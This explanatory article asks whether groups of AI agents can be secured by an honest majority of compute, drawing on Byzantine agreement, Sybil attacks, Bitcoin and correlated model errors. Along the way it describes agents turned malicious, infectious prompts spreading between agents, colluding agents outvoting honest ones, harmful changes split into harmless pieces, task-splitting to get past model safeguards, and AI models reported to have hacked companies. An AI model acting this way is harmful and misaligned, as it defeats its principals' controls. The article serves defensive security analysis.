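# Can multi-agent AI systems rely on an honest majority of compute?

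## What an honest majority of compute would mean

Many shared computer systems are built to keep working even when some participants lie. This usually requires the liars to remain a minority, measured by number of participants, money or, in Bitcoin, computing power. AI agents, which are programs built on AI models, now also work in groups, passing messages, dividing up tasks and voting on decisions, and some designers protect these groups in the same way. The majority-of-compute assumption is that more than half of the computing power ("compute") running such agents, in one system or in the world, serves honest parties and does what they intend. The assumption has no settled name in the literature, but parts of it appear in work on distributed computing, research on the security of AI agents, and a political argument about who should have access to powerful models.

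### Ten agents and a vote

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, usually a large language model, picks the next step and carries it out by running commands, sending messages or calling other software. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or a shared environment.

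The agents in a multi-agent system can all run the same model. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run as many separate instances, or model copies, as their machines allow. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, sets the boundary of a system by which agents interact rather than by model, so ten copies of one model that message each other count as a system of ten agents.

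Suppose a company lets ten agents vote on proposed changes to its servers, such as a new rule about which outside machines may connect to the customer database. Each agent reads the proposal, tests it if it can, and votes. Six approvals put the change into effect. If the new rule would let a thief in, the company is safe as long as at least five agents reject it.

An honest agent follows the system's rules and its principal's intent. A malicious agent works against the system, whether because an attacker introduced it or took it over, or because it became malicious on its own. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish harmful aims that a human operator specified from aims that emerged inside the model during training, with mixed cases in between. The damage may look the same, but the remedies differ, since tighter access controls don't fix a badly trained model. The researchers also adopt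 a worst-case assumption from ordinary computer security, that a single adversary controls all the compromised machines.

An honest agent can still be wrong, and the literature's terms can be confusing. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses "honest" for every agent that is not an adversary, including agents that follow the protocol and still answer wrongly. (A "Byzantine" participant may behave in any way, including lying and conspiring.) The paper calls agents "reliable" only if they are neither adversarial nor faulty, and assumes that reliable agents cannot tell a mistake from a lie. Counting votes does not separate the two either, so an honest agent that misreads the database rule and approves it helps the thief as much as the thief's own agent does.

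### Why count computation at all

Counting agents is a poor way to establish an honest majority, because one person can easily register a great many of them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed this in early 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, which had gained access to the site's database, found that 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site put no limit on how fast anyone could register more. Fortune (2026) gave a slightly later total of 1.6 million agents and reported that one researcher, Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If so, he controlled about 60 per cent of the agents and would have won every vote in a system that gave each agent one vote. Security researchers use the term Sybil attack for gaining influence by creating many false identities.

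Computation is much harder to multiply than accounts. Running a model takes chips, electricity and time, and a chip can produce only so much text per second, however many agents share it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writes in his August 2026 letter *The Future is for Everyone* that compute will be finite however intelligent AI becomes, so every use of it comes at the expense of another. If votes were weighted by computation, a million accounts on one machine would together have no more voting power than a single account on that machine.

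That is a real attraction, but the amount of computation doesn't show whom it serves or for what purpose. A stolen chip does as much work as one used by its owner.

### Three readings of the assumption

People who lean on an honest majority of compute can mean rather different things by it.

An honest majority of compute can mean that honest participants hold most of the voting weight in a protocol. The company would give participants votes in proportion to the computation they can prove they have done, and a majority of votes would decide. "Honest" here means only that a participant follows the protocol.

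Another is redundancy, which means spending more compute on more agents and taking the answer that most of them give. This is useful even without an attacker, because it also guards against ordinary mistakes. If each of the ten agents wrongly approves a bad change one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, six or more will approve it in only about one vote in 6,800. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong one time in ten. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) uses redundancy as a defence against malicious agents. For each part of a task, the system picks the response most consistent with a sufficiently large subset of the others, and the paper offers a proof and experiments to show that this works while malicious agents are a minority. According to the paper, the proof also needs the benign agents' answers to cluster around the right one, and the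 guarantee may not hold where they don't.

The last meaning is a balance across society, in which defenders run more AI than attackers do. Zuckerberg makes this case most plainly in his letter. He argues that defenders will have more compute than attackers, just as police forces and armies have more weapons than criminals, and so will get far more intelligence out of identical models. He adds that defenders will sometimes have better models too, and points to companies that patched their systems with openly available models during the recent security incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Time reported an earlier version of the argument, in which governments and institutions with more compute keep bad actors with less in check, provided that everyone has models of a similar generation.

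Two critics dispute different parts of Zuckerberg's argument. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist quoted in Time, questioned who would hold the compute, replying that not all large actors are benevolent. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, doubts that the holders would be in control. Fortune (2026) quoted him asking what makes Meta think anyone could control something far smarter than themselves, after AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Zuckerberg's letter also says that society ensures that defenders always have greater power and resources, but this is closer to a requirement than a finding, and someone would have to check whether it is true of AI compute.

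Evidence for one meaning does not carry over to the others. An experiment in which ten agents answer better than one does not show that defenders use more compute than attackers. Similarly, a fair system of weighted votes can still approve a bad change because most of the voters misread it.

### Five conditions

For an honest majority of compute to keep a system safe, five things have to be true:

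1. Nobody can fake weight.
2. Honest parties hold most of it.
3. Their agents stay honest.
4. Their errors are not shared.
5. Holding most of it is enough to resist attack.

Any of them can fail while the other four hold.

An attacker can fake voting weight by registering many accounts. Suppose the company lets anybody register a reviewer and gives each reviewer one vote. Ten honest agents run on ten machines. An attacker with one machine registers eleven accounts on it and wins by eleven votes to ten, although honest parties own ten of the eleven machines. This is why Yang and colleagues call any claim of the form "safe while fewer than so many per cent are malicious" incomplete until the rules on admission and identity settle who counts. Some systems also let agents start further agents while they run, which changes the total from which the percentage is calculated.

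Closing registration and measuring computation perfectly would fix that problem, but the company could still lose. If it invites partner firms to supply the ten agents, one criminal group might control the firms behind six of them. Every agent's weight would be genuine, but the criminals would control most of it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, worry in particular about this case, where agents belong to different organisations with no common authority. Colluding agents can then form a quorum (the number whose agreement makes a decision count) and outvote the honest ones. They point out that banning collusion doesn't help much, because the ban could also prohibit cooperation.

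Suppose the company owns all ten machines and admits no outsiders. An intruder gets into the files that hold the agents' standing instructions and rewrites them for six of the agents. The company then loses the vote six to four, although it still owns 100 per cent of the compute. An attacker could also hide text in the proposed change that makes an agent approve it and repeat the text in its comments to the other agents. This is called an infectious prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists it among the reasons that the classical theory of fault tolerance fits AI agents badly. The theory assumes a fixed limit on the number of bad participants, but the proportion of bad agents can rise as an infection spreads.

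Agents can make the same error without an attacker. If the ten agents are copies of one model that has a blind spot about database rules, all ten can wrongly approve the same action. As Yang and colleagues put it, agreement alone does not establish independent support.

The easiest condition to overlook is that a majority must be enough to protect the system. Suppose six agents are honest and four are malicious, and a change needs seven matching votes. There is no central counter, so the agents tell one another how they vote. They must choose between two versions of a change, A and B, either of which would work alone but which cannot run side by side. The honest agents split three and three. The four malicious agents tell the first three that they back A and the other three that they back B. Each version now appears to have seven votes, so half of the servers install A, half install B, and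 the service breaks, even though 60 per cent of the voters are honest. With three malicious agents and seven honest ones, this attack would fail, because the most even split among the honest agents would be four to three, and only one version could reach seven votes. This is why many designs require that fewer than a third of the agents be malicious, rather than fewer than half. An attacker may also ignore the vote. If one of the ten agents holds the administrator's password, taking over that agent is enough.

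### Systems that already rely on it

Olas, a blockchain project for autonomous AI agents, publishes a threat model that describes the attacks its designers have in mind. In Olas's terms, the company's whole approval service would be one agent, and the ten voters would be its instances, run by independent operators. A majority of the instances must run the agreed code, and to guarantee that the service runs, typically no more than a third of them (three of the ten) can be malicious. A malicious instance may deviate from the code in any way. Every operator locks up a deposit for each instance on the blockchain where the agent is registered. If an instance misbehaves, the others can submit proof of the fraud, and the culprit loses its deposit. The owner, who sets up the service and can shut it down, also locks up a deposit, but Olas assumes that the owner acts honestly.

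The design does fairly well against the five conditions, but it doesn't protect against shared error. The deposits make false identities and cheating expensive, and the limit of a third addresses the split vote. But if the agreed code calls a model that misjudges the database rule, all ten instances will misjudge it even though they run the code faithfully, so there is no fraud to prove.

Research prototypes make similar assumptions. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has one group of agents write answers and another group score them, and assumes an honest majority in each. It also relies heavily on the assumption that honest agents, even when they answer poorly, deviate no more than a known probability distribution would predict. *MAS-Shield* (2025) has auditors check the work of other agents and assumes that an attacker controls fewer than a third of the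 auditors.

All three of these count agents or instances rather than computation, so designers already rely on an honest majority of participants. That becomes a claim about compute only if something ties the number of participants to the computation behind them, and Olas ties it to money instead.

### Why safe agents may not make a safe group

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deny that someone can establish honesty one agent at a time and then add up the results, as any count of honest agents assumes. They write that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They trace this to agents knowing different things, networks that amplify small disturbances, shared state (memory or files that several agents read and write), and aims that belong to the group but to no single member.

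The ten voters could fail like this without casting a bad vote. An attacker could split the harmful change into three proposals, one that opens a connection, one that adds an account and one that turns off a log. Each is harmless by itself, so the voters approve all three. Yang and colleagues cite work in which harmless fragments of a prompt became harmful when combined, and other work in which truthful reports led a group to a false belief.

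The best figure Schroeder de Witt and colleagues offer comes from a 2024 experiment by Jones and others. An attacker who divided the job of writing vulnerable code between a strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. But a human attacker handed out the pieces, and somebody had already removed the weaker model's safeguards, so this is not quite a case of honest agents going wrong together.

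The same researchers say they are anticipating threats that have rarely been seen in practice so far, and they acknowledge that a group might be built to be more robust than a single agent. Yang and colleagues also caution that the same architecture may raise or lower the risk depending on the models and roles, and that some group failures are only single-agent weaknesses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security*, a call for research proposals, still lists as open questions which vulnerabilities groups have that single agents lack and how well cooperation survives the injection of a few malicious agents. Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a failure comes from the interaction between agents by removing that interaction and seeing whether the failure remains. For the ten voters, that would mean holding the vote twice, once with the agents able to read each other's comments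 and once without.

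## What has been proved about honest majorities in distributed systems

Some of the designs described so far work while malicious agents stay below half of the group, and others only while they stay below a third. Computer scientists proved both limits before there were AI agents, first for machines that had to keep working when some of their parts failed, and later for digital currencies, where some participants try to steal. Each proof depends on conditions about who can join, how quickly messages arrive and what a participant can fake, so it applies to a group of AI agents only if the group meets those conditions.

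### Why two thirds are not enough

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped with their army around an enemy city, able to communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

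Suppose one of three generals is a traitor. The commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Despite the conflicting reports, Lieutenant 1 has to attack because the commander is loyal.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and the lieutenants honestly report their orders to each other. Lieutenant 1 hears what he heard before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys his order and retreats. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, although two thirds of the generals are loyal. No rule works in both cases, because Lieutenant 1 has the same evidence in each.

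Larger groups have the same problem. If nine generals had a method for coping with three traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one, by each playing the parts of three of the nine. The one traitor would then play three traitors, which the method can handle. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such method exists. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

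With four generals and one traitor, the problem is solvable. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander said, and each goes with the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true versions and one false one. A lying commander may send three different orders, but the lieutenants all end up with the same three versions and reach the same result. More traitors require more rounds, in which the generals report what others reported to them. For ten generals and three traitors, the paper's method takes 3,609 messages to pass on a single order.

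### What signatures change

Lieutenant 2 could do damage only because he could misreport the commander's order. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, the lieutenants can show each other the signed orders they received. If two of those orders contradict each other, the lieutenants know the commander is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, loyal generals can pass on an order correctly however many traitors there are.

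This only solves the problem of getting one general's message to everyone, and a vote still needs an honest majority. If each of the ten generals broadcasts his opinion this way, all the loyal ones will count the same votes, but six traitors will still outvote four loyal generals. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, had introduced the problem in 1980. In his note on that paper, Lamport writes that 2*n* + 1 processors are enough to tolerate *n* faulty ones if they use digital signatures. The 1982 theorem requires fewer for passing on an order, but a vote needs 2*n* + 1 so that the honest processors have a majority of one.

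### How quorums overlap

The generals can also tell when a message is missing. Computers on the internet often can't, because a crashed participant looks the same as one whose messages are late. A group that waits for everybody may wait forever, so practical systems act once a quorum has agreed. A common arrangement has *N* = 3*f* + 1 participants, of whom at most *f* are malicious, and a quorum of 2*f* + 1. For the company's ten voting agents, that means up to three malicious agents and a quorum of seven.

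Suppose a system has ten agents, at most three of them malicious, and a change needs a quorum of seven votes. If one quorum approves change A and another approves the conflicting change B, the two must share at least four members, because their fourteen votes come from only ten agents. At least one of those four is honest, and an honest agent doesn't vote for both changes, so A and B can't both pass. The malicious agents also can't block a decision by staying silent, because the honest agents are enough for a quorum.

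Other quorum sizes break one of these guarantees. Two groups of six might share only two agents, both malicious, and then A and B could both pass. A quorum of eight would prevent that, but the seven honest agents could not decide anything without a malicious one. With four malicious agents, no quorum size works. Any two quorums would have to share at least five agents to guarantee that one of them is honest. That requires a quorum of eight, and only six agents are honest. In general, a quorum must be larger than (*N* + *f*)/2 for safety and no larger than *N* − *f* for progress, and both are possible only if *N* is greater than 3*f*.

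*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) sets out the limits for a system whose honest members are all on a known list and all online. If messages arrive within a known time, agreement is possible while malicious members hold less than half of the weight. If messages may suffer unpredictable delays, the limit falls to a third, even if everyone signs their messages, because it comes from the uncertainty about timing. A designer who wants to rely on a bare majority therefore has to guarantee that messages arrive within a known time, as well as that honest agents hold most of the weight.

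### Why counting identities fails

These results assume that the group knows who its members are. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether computers with no prior contact can establish that they are separate participants when no central authority vouches for them. He argued that the only direct test is to make them do something together that one machine could not do alone.

One of his tests is a computational puzzle. The challenger sends out a large random number, and the recipient has to find values that, when combined with that number and put through a hash function, give a result ending in a set number of zeros. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length, and the fastest known way to get those zeros is to try one value after another. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

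Douceur proved four limits on what such tests can achieve:

- An attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest machine can pass as a thousand participants, because the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest machine to solve.
- The challenger has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can pass the test under one name, then under another, and so on without limit.
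- If participants can join because existing members vouch for them, malicious members can vouch for any number of invented ones once there are enough of them to meet the requirement.
- Even if the number of malicious members is too small for that, honest members must all run their tests at the same time. If a hundred honest members test newcomers at different times and ten vouchers are enough, one attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and gain ten places. A system that can survive a third of its identities being malicious would then survive only a thirtieth of its participants being malicious.

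Douceur concluded that large systems can't meet these conditions in practice and need some authority to certify identities. This is a problem for an open network where strangers' agents come and go, but not for a company that runs its own ten agents, because the company is itself such an authority.

### Votes by computing power

Douceur treated it as a weakness that a participant's influence grows with its hardware. Nakamoto's 2008 paper, *Bitcoin*, based the system's design on that relationship. If influence follows computing power anyway, the system can count work instead of participants, which Nakamoto described as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote".

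Participants called miners gather new payments into a block and look for a number that makes the block's hash begin with enough zeros. Whoever finds one adds the block to the chain and collects a reward. Each block includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old block must redo the work on that block and all later ones. Everybody treats the chain that took the most work, usually the longest, as the true record.

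Nakamoto worried that a buyer could spend the same money twice. The buyer pays a merchant, receives the goods, and then publishes a longer chain, prepared in secret, in which the money went back to the buyer. To guard against this, the merchant waits until miners have added *z* blocks after the one containing the payment before handing over the goods.

The outcome depends on a race. Let *p* be the probability that honest miners find the next block and *q* the probability that the attacker does, so that *p* + *q* = 1. These are also their shares of the computing power. If the attacker is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever drawing level is

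$$Q_z = (q/p)^z \quad \text{if } q < p, \qquad Q_z = 1 \quad \text{if } q \ge p.$$

Nakamoto takes this from a textbook result about gamblers. Call *r* the chance that an attacker who is one block behind ever catches up. With probability *q* the attacker finds the next block and catches up. With probability *p* the honest miners find it, and the attacker falls two blocks behind. The chance of catching up from there is *r*², because the attacker must make up one block twice. So *r* = *q* + *pr*², which is true only if *r* is 1 or *q*/*p*. For an attacker with less than half of the computing power, *r* is *q*/*p*. Making up *z* blocks means doing this *z* times, so the chance is (*q*/*p*)ᶻ. An attacker with half or more of the computing power always catches up eventually.

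For an attacker with 10 per cent of the power, *q*/*p* is one ninth, so each further block divides the chance of success by nine. But this flatters the merchant, because the attacker was also mining while the merchant waited and may be much less than *z* blocks behind. Nakamoto therefore treats the attacker's secret progress as random, with an average of λ = *zq*/*p* blocks, and averages the chance of catching up over all the possibilities:

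$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{z} \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}\left(1 - (q/p)^{z-k}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of blocks the attacker has found in secret. The white paper gives these results:

| Blocks the merchant waits for | Attacker with 10% of the power | Attacker with 30% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 4.2% |
| Wait needed to get below 0.1% | 5 blocks | 24 blocks |

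Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles so that a block appears about every ten minutes, which makes the waits in the last row about fifty minutes and four hours. Against an attacker with 45 per cent of the compute, Nakamoto's figure is 340 blocks, or more than two days. An honest majority of 55 per cent eventually wins, but it gives little protection to a merchant who acts within the hour.

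Nakamoto's formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes that honest blocks arrive exactly on schedule. *A Combinatorial-Probabilistic Analysis of Bitcoin Attacks* (Georgiadis and Zeilberger, 2018) describes the formula as approximate and credits Meni Rosenfeld with the exact probability. Allowing for chance in the timing of the honest blocks as well as the attacker's roughly doubles the 10 per cent attacker's chance of success after five blocks, to 0.18 per cent, though it still falls exponentially as the merchant waits longer.

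Nakamoto points out that even an attacker who wins the race can't create coins from nothing or take money that belonged to somebody else, because every honest participant checks each payment against the rules and refuses invalid ones. The attacker can only take back their own recent payments. Nakamoto also argued that somebody with most of the computing power would earn more by mining honestly than by undermining a currency they own, but this is an argument about motives that no theorem backs.

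### Profiting from a minority

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, found that miners with less than half of the mining power can earn more through a strategy called selfish mining than by following the rules. The usual belief had been that such miners did best by following the rules, since their rewards would match their share of the work.

Suppose a pool of miners finds a block and keeps it secret. Everyone else keeps working from the last public block, while the pool works from its hidden one. If the pool finds a second block before the others find any, it is two blocks ahead. It then releases one hidden block for each block the others publish, until its lead shrinks to one, when it publishes the rest. Its chain is now the longest, so everyone adopts it, and the blocks the others found in the meantime earn nothing.

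The pool's risk comes at the start. If the others find a block while the pool is hiding only one, it publishes at once, and two chains of equal length compete. Which one survives depends on where the other miners go next. Eyal and Sirer call the proportion of them that builds on the pool's block γ (gamma). A pool with a share α (alpha) of the total power earns more than its share when

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma} < \alpha < \frac{1}{2}.$$

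If no honest miners follow the pool in a tie (γ = 0), selfish mining is profitable only for a pool with more than a third of the mining power. If they split evenly, the threshold falls to a quarter, and if they all follow the pool, selfish mining is profitable for a pool of any size. By the paper's revenue formula, a pool with 30 per cent of the power would collect about 27 per cent of the rewards when γ is 0 and about 33 per cent when honest miners split evenly. A pool with 40 per cent would collect about 48 per cent even when γ is 0.

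At the time, Bitcoin miners choosing between equally long chains built on whichever block they received first. Eyal and Sirer argued that a pool could exploit this with a Sybil attack, adding many fake participants that did no mining and only passed on messages, so that the pool's block spread faster than its rival. This takes almost no computation and brings γ, the share of honest miners who build on the pool's block in a tie, close to 1. Weighting votes by work protected the vote count but not the network that carried the messages, and an attacker who controls the channels between AI agents would have a similar opening. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between equal chains, which would split honest miners evenly and set the threshold for profitable selfish mining at a quarter of the mining power.

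Eyal and Sirer also predicted that the extra profit would attract other miners until the pool held a majority. This prediction is much less certain than the formula, because it assumes that miners care only about revenue. They acknowledged that some miners might refuse to join out of loyalty to the system, but expected few to do so. Attackers have obtained majorities on some real blockchains by various means, which a later section describes.

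Any honest majority therefore depends on participants having an incentive to be honest. The quorum argument above assumes that seven of the ten agents are honest. If the agents belong to ten different firms and a few of them can gain by withholding what they know, the argument also needs a reason to expect that they won't.

### When nobody knows who is taking part

Bitcoin gives only a probability that a payment is final, and it needs messages to arrive reasonably quickly. No equally open design could remove either limitation. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden study systems whose participants are unknown, may leave at any time, and may use any number of identities. They prove that agreement is impossible in these systems unless a scarce resource limits what each participant can do, which generalizes Douceur's conclusion.

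With such a resource and timely messages, agreement is possible with high probability, but not with certainty, while malicious participants hold less than half of the resource. Any protocol that makes no random choices can run forever without the honest participants finishing, even if the malicious ones hold a tiny share of the resource and only pass messages on late. The same two researchers had already proved, in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), that deterministic agreement is impossible for decentralised systems of this kind.

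If messages can also be delayed unpredictably, even agreement with high probability is impossible, whether or not every participant is honest. For example, the company's agents might run in two data centres, five in each, and the connection between them might fail. If agents can shut down whenever they like, neither group can tell whether the other five have shut down, in which case the remaining five should carry on, or are still running and deciding something else. Each group has to risk either contradicting the other or never reaching a decision. This matters especially for AI agents because people start and stop them all the time.

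A system can avoid this problem if it keeps a list of its members and can count on the honest ones to stay online. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that, under these conditions, a protocol based on stake (money that participants have locked up) works despite unpredictable delays, as long as malicious participants hold less than a third of the stake. However, an attacker may buy old cryptographic keys from people who have since withdrawn their money and use them to write a false history. The total stake is public, so everyone can work out what two thirds of it is, but there is no public total for computing power because each owner's hardware is private. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite a proof that, for this reason among others, pure proof-of-work systems can't use quorums of the kind described above. Some hybrids, such as Byzcoin, combine proof of work with quorums, but they also depend on listed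 participants staying online. A rule that decisions need "two thirds of the compute" therefore requires a trustworthy register of compute.

### Why proof of work does not measure AI compute

A solution to a Bitcoin puzzle is evidence of computation that others can't observe directly. Anyone can check the solution with one hash, nobody knows a shortcut to finding it, and it is tied to one block, so a miner can't reuse it. An AI agent's work has none of these properties. If an agent votes to approve the new database rule, the message is the same whether a large model spent an hour testing the rule or a one-line script printed "approve". A long explanation doesn't show that the agent tested the rule, because a small model can write one with little compute. The company could check by running the same model on the same proposal, but this would take about as much compute as the original work, and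 an honest agent's answer might differ the second time because many models partly randomise their output.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes three ways to make a model's work checkable. The first attaches a cryptographic proof to the computation, the second accepts a result unless someone proves it wrong within a set period, and the third uses special hardware to certify which software ran. They differ in how much computation they add and in whom the user has to trust. None of them can show that an answer is sensible. The survey notes that engineers can formally verify a simple rule-based program against its specification, but with current methods cannot do so for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

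The company could instead make its agents solve hash puzzles and weight their votes accordingly, but this would measure hashing power rather than the capacity to run models. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for hashing, and somebody with a warehouse full of them could outvote a data centre full of AI chips without running a single model. The puzzles would also take up chip time that the agents could use to examine the proposal.

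A vote among agents also has no equivalent of the race between an attacker and honest miners. A Bitcoin payment becomes safer over time because an attacker has to redo all the work that honest miners have added on top of it. If ten agents approve a change at noon and spend the afternoon on other tasks, that later computation doesn't protect the decision. The factor (*q*/*p*)^*z* measures the protection from accumulated work, so it doesn't apply to the agents' vote.

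### What carries over to AI agents

The quorum results apply to AI agents as long as somebody fixes the list of agents and gives each one a signing key. The company can run standard agreement software beneath its ten agents. If at most three are malicious, every honest agent will then have the same record of which changes passed and in what order, however badly the models reason. This guarantee holds only if honest agents never sign two conflicting votes, so ordinary code should hold each agent's key and refuse to sign a vote that conflicts with an earlier one. If the model can use the key freely, an infectious prompt may cause it to sign both votes, and the agent then counts toward the limit of three malicious agents.

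Agents that share the same record may still act differently. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that conventional systems stay consistent because every machine does the same thing when given the same command. If the agreed record contains an instruction in plain English, such as "tighten access to the customer database", each agent may carry it out differently. To prevent this, the record would have to contain the exact commands.

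No one proved that the majority's decision would be right, either. In their 1982 paper, Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a small number of traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they explicitly declined to define a bad plan. They observed that traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither option could then be called bad. That reasoning works for two battle plans of similar merit, but not for the database rule, which either lets a thief in or doesn't, however evenly the honest agents are split. They also acknowledged that if a radar sends wrong data to several computers, their algorithms can only ensure that all the computers use the same wrong data.

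Bitcoin participants don't vote on whether a payment is valid. Each runs a mechanical check and rejects invalid payments, and the majority of computing power decides only which of two otherwise valid payments came first. He and Yu describe this kind of check as a condition that a proposal must satisfy before anyone can approve it. They consider cases where no program can do the checking and a committee of AI agents must judge instead. Such a committee can approve a harmful change even if every member follows the voting protocol.

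Some parts of the judgement may still be mechanical. If the company never wants its customer database open to the public internet, each server can check every approved change and refuse to install one that would open it that way, even if all ten agents voted for the change.

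## Why agents that share a model are not independent voters

The company's ten agents can follow the voting protocol and still approve a harmful change if enough of them misjudge it. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote guards against such mistakes only under certain conditions, one of which is that the voters' mistakes are independent.

### The jury theorem

Suppose *n* voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*. Their mistakes are independent, so learning that one voter got a question wrong tells you nothing about whether another did. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

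$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) applies the theorem to language models and explains that *P* approaches 1 as the group grows if *p* is above one half. If *p* is below one half, *P* approaches 0, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

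If nine agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least five of them will be wrong together in about 2 per cent of votes. With 25 agents, the majority is wrong about once in 2,700 votes. On these assumptions, adding agents is a very cheap way to improve reliability, since running 25 costs 25 times as much as running one.

Now suppose that half of each agent's error comes from a common cause. For example, the agents may all run a model that learned from outdated documentation that a dangerous database setting is safe. On 10 per cent of proposals, this misleads all nine agents at once. On the other 90 per cent, each agent errs independently one time in nine, which brings its total error back to 20 per cent. The majority is then wrong with probability

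$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.101.$$

The second term is the chance that five or more agents happen to err separately, and adding agents shrinks only that term.

| Agents | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if half the error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

Voting still halves the error here, but adding more agents can't bring it below 10 per cent. The company also couldn't discover the problem by testing its agents one at a time, because each is wrong 20 per cent of the time in both columns.

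### Measuring how much error is shared

Real errors rarely divide this neatly into shared and separate halves, so researchers usually describe them by a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if two agents err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *N* agents, which measures how much that share fluctuates from one question to the next:

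$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If ρ is 0, the variance approaches 0 as *N* grows. Otherwise it levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) turns the same formula into an effective number of voters, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). In the example with the common cause, ρ is 0.44, so the nine agents are equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more agents could never raise that number above 2.25.

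The effective number is only a rough guide to safety because it describes how much the votes scatter, not how often a majority errs. As He and Yu point out, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often many agents fail at once. For example, three agents might each err half the time, with any two erring together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. If they really are independent, all three err together one time in eight. But if the number of agents in error is always odd, all three err together one time in four, and if it is always even, they never do. Every test on pairs of agents would give the same result in all three cases.

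To get from correlation to a wrong majority, one has to assume something about how errors arise. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that an agent's performance on a question depends partly on a difficulty that all the agents face and partly on noise of its own. An agent errs when the combined score falls below a threshold. If every agent has accuracy α and every pair has correlation ρ in these scores, the error of an unlimited number of agents is

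$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts scores into probabilities. This is a floor for any way of combining the answers, including the best possible one. Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 among twelve models answering medical questions. For agents that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, that value gives a floor of about 13 per cent.

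### The Honest Quorum Problem

None of these calculations includes an attacker. He and Yu study groups that contain both malicious agents and honest agents that make the same mistakes. They call an agent "honest" if it follows the voting protocol, even if its judgement is wrong. They say a protocol has the Honest Quorum Problem when enough honest agents can sign their approval of the same invalid change for it to pass.

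In their example, which is close to the company's, an operator asks to give a software account the power to change a live system. The account could previously only read certain settings. Each agent receives the same request and evidence and votes once. A quorum approves the change even though it breaks a boundary meant to keep parts of the system separate, and the record of the vote would show nothing wrong.

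Honest mistakes can do two kinds of damage, so He and Yu give each its own budget:

- *e* is a limit on how many honest agents wrongly approve the same harmful change.
- *u* is a limit on how many honest agents fail to provide usable support for a good change, because they reject it, abstain, time out or return something the system can't read.

Neither is an absolute maximum. If *F* is the number of honest agents that wrongly approve a harmful change, then

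$$e_\delta = \inf\{e : \Pr[F > e] \le \delta\},$$

which is the smallest limit that *F* exceeds with probability no greater than δ (delta), a risk that the designer chooses. The budget *u* has its own chosen risk.

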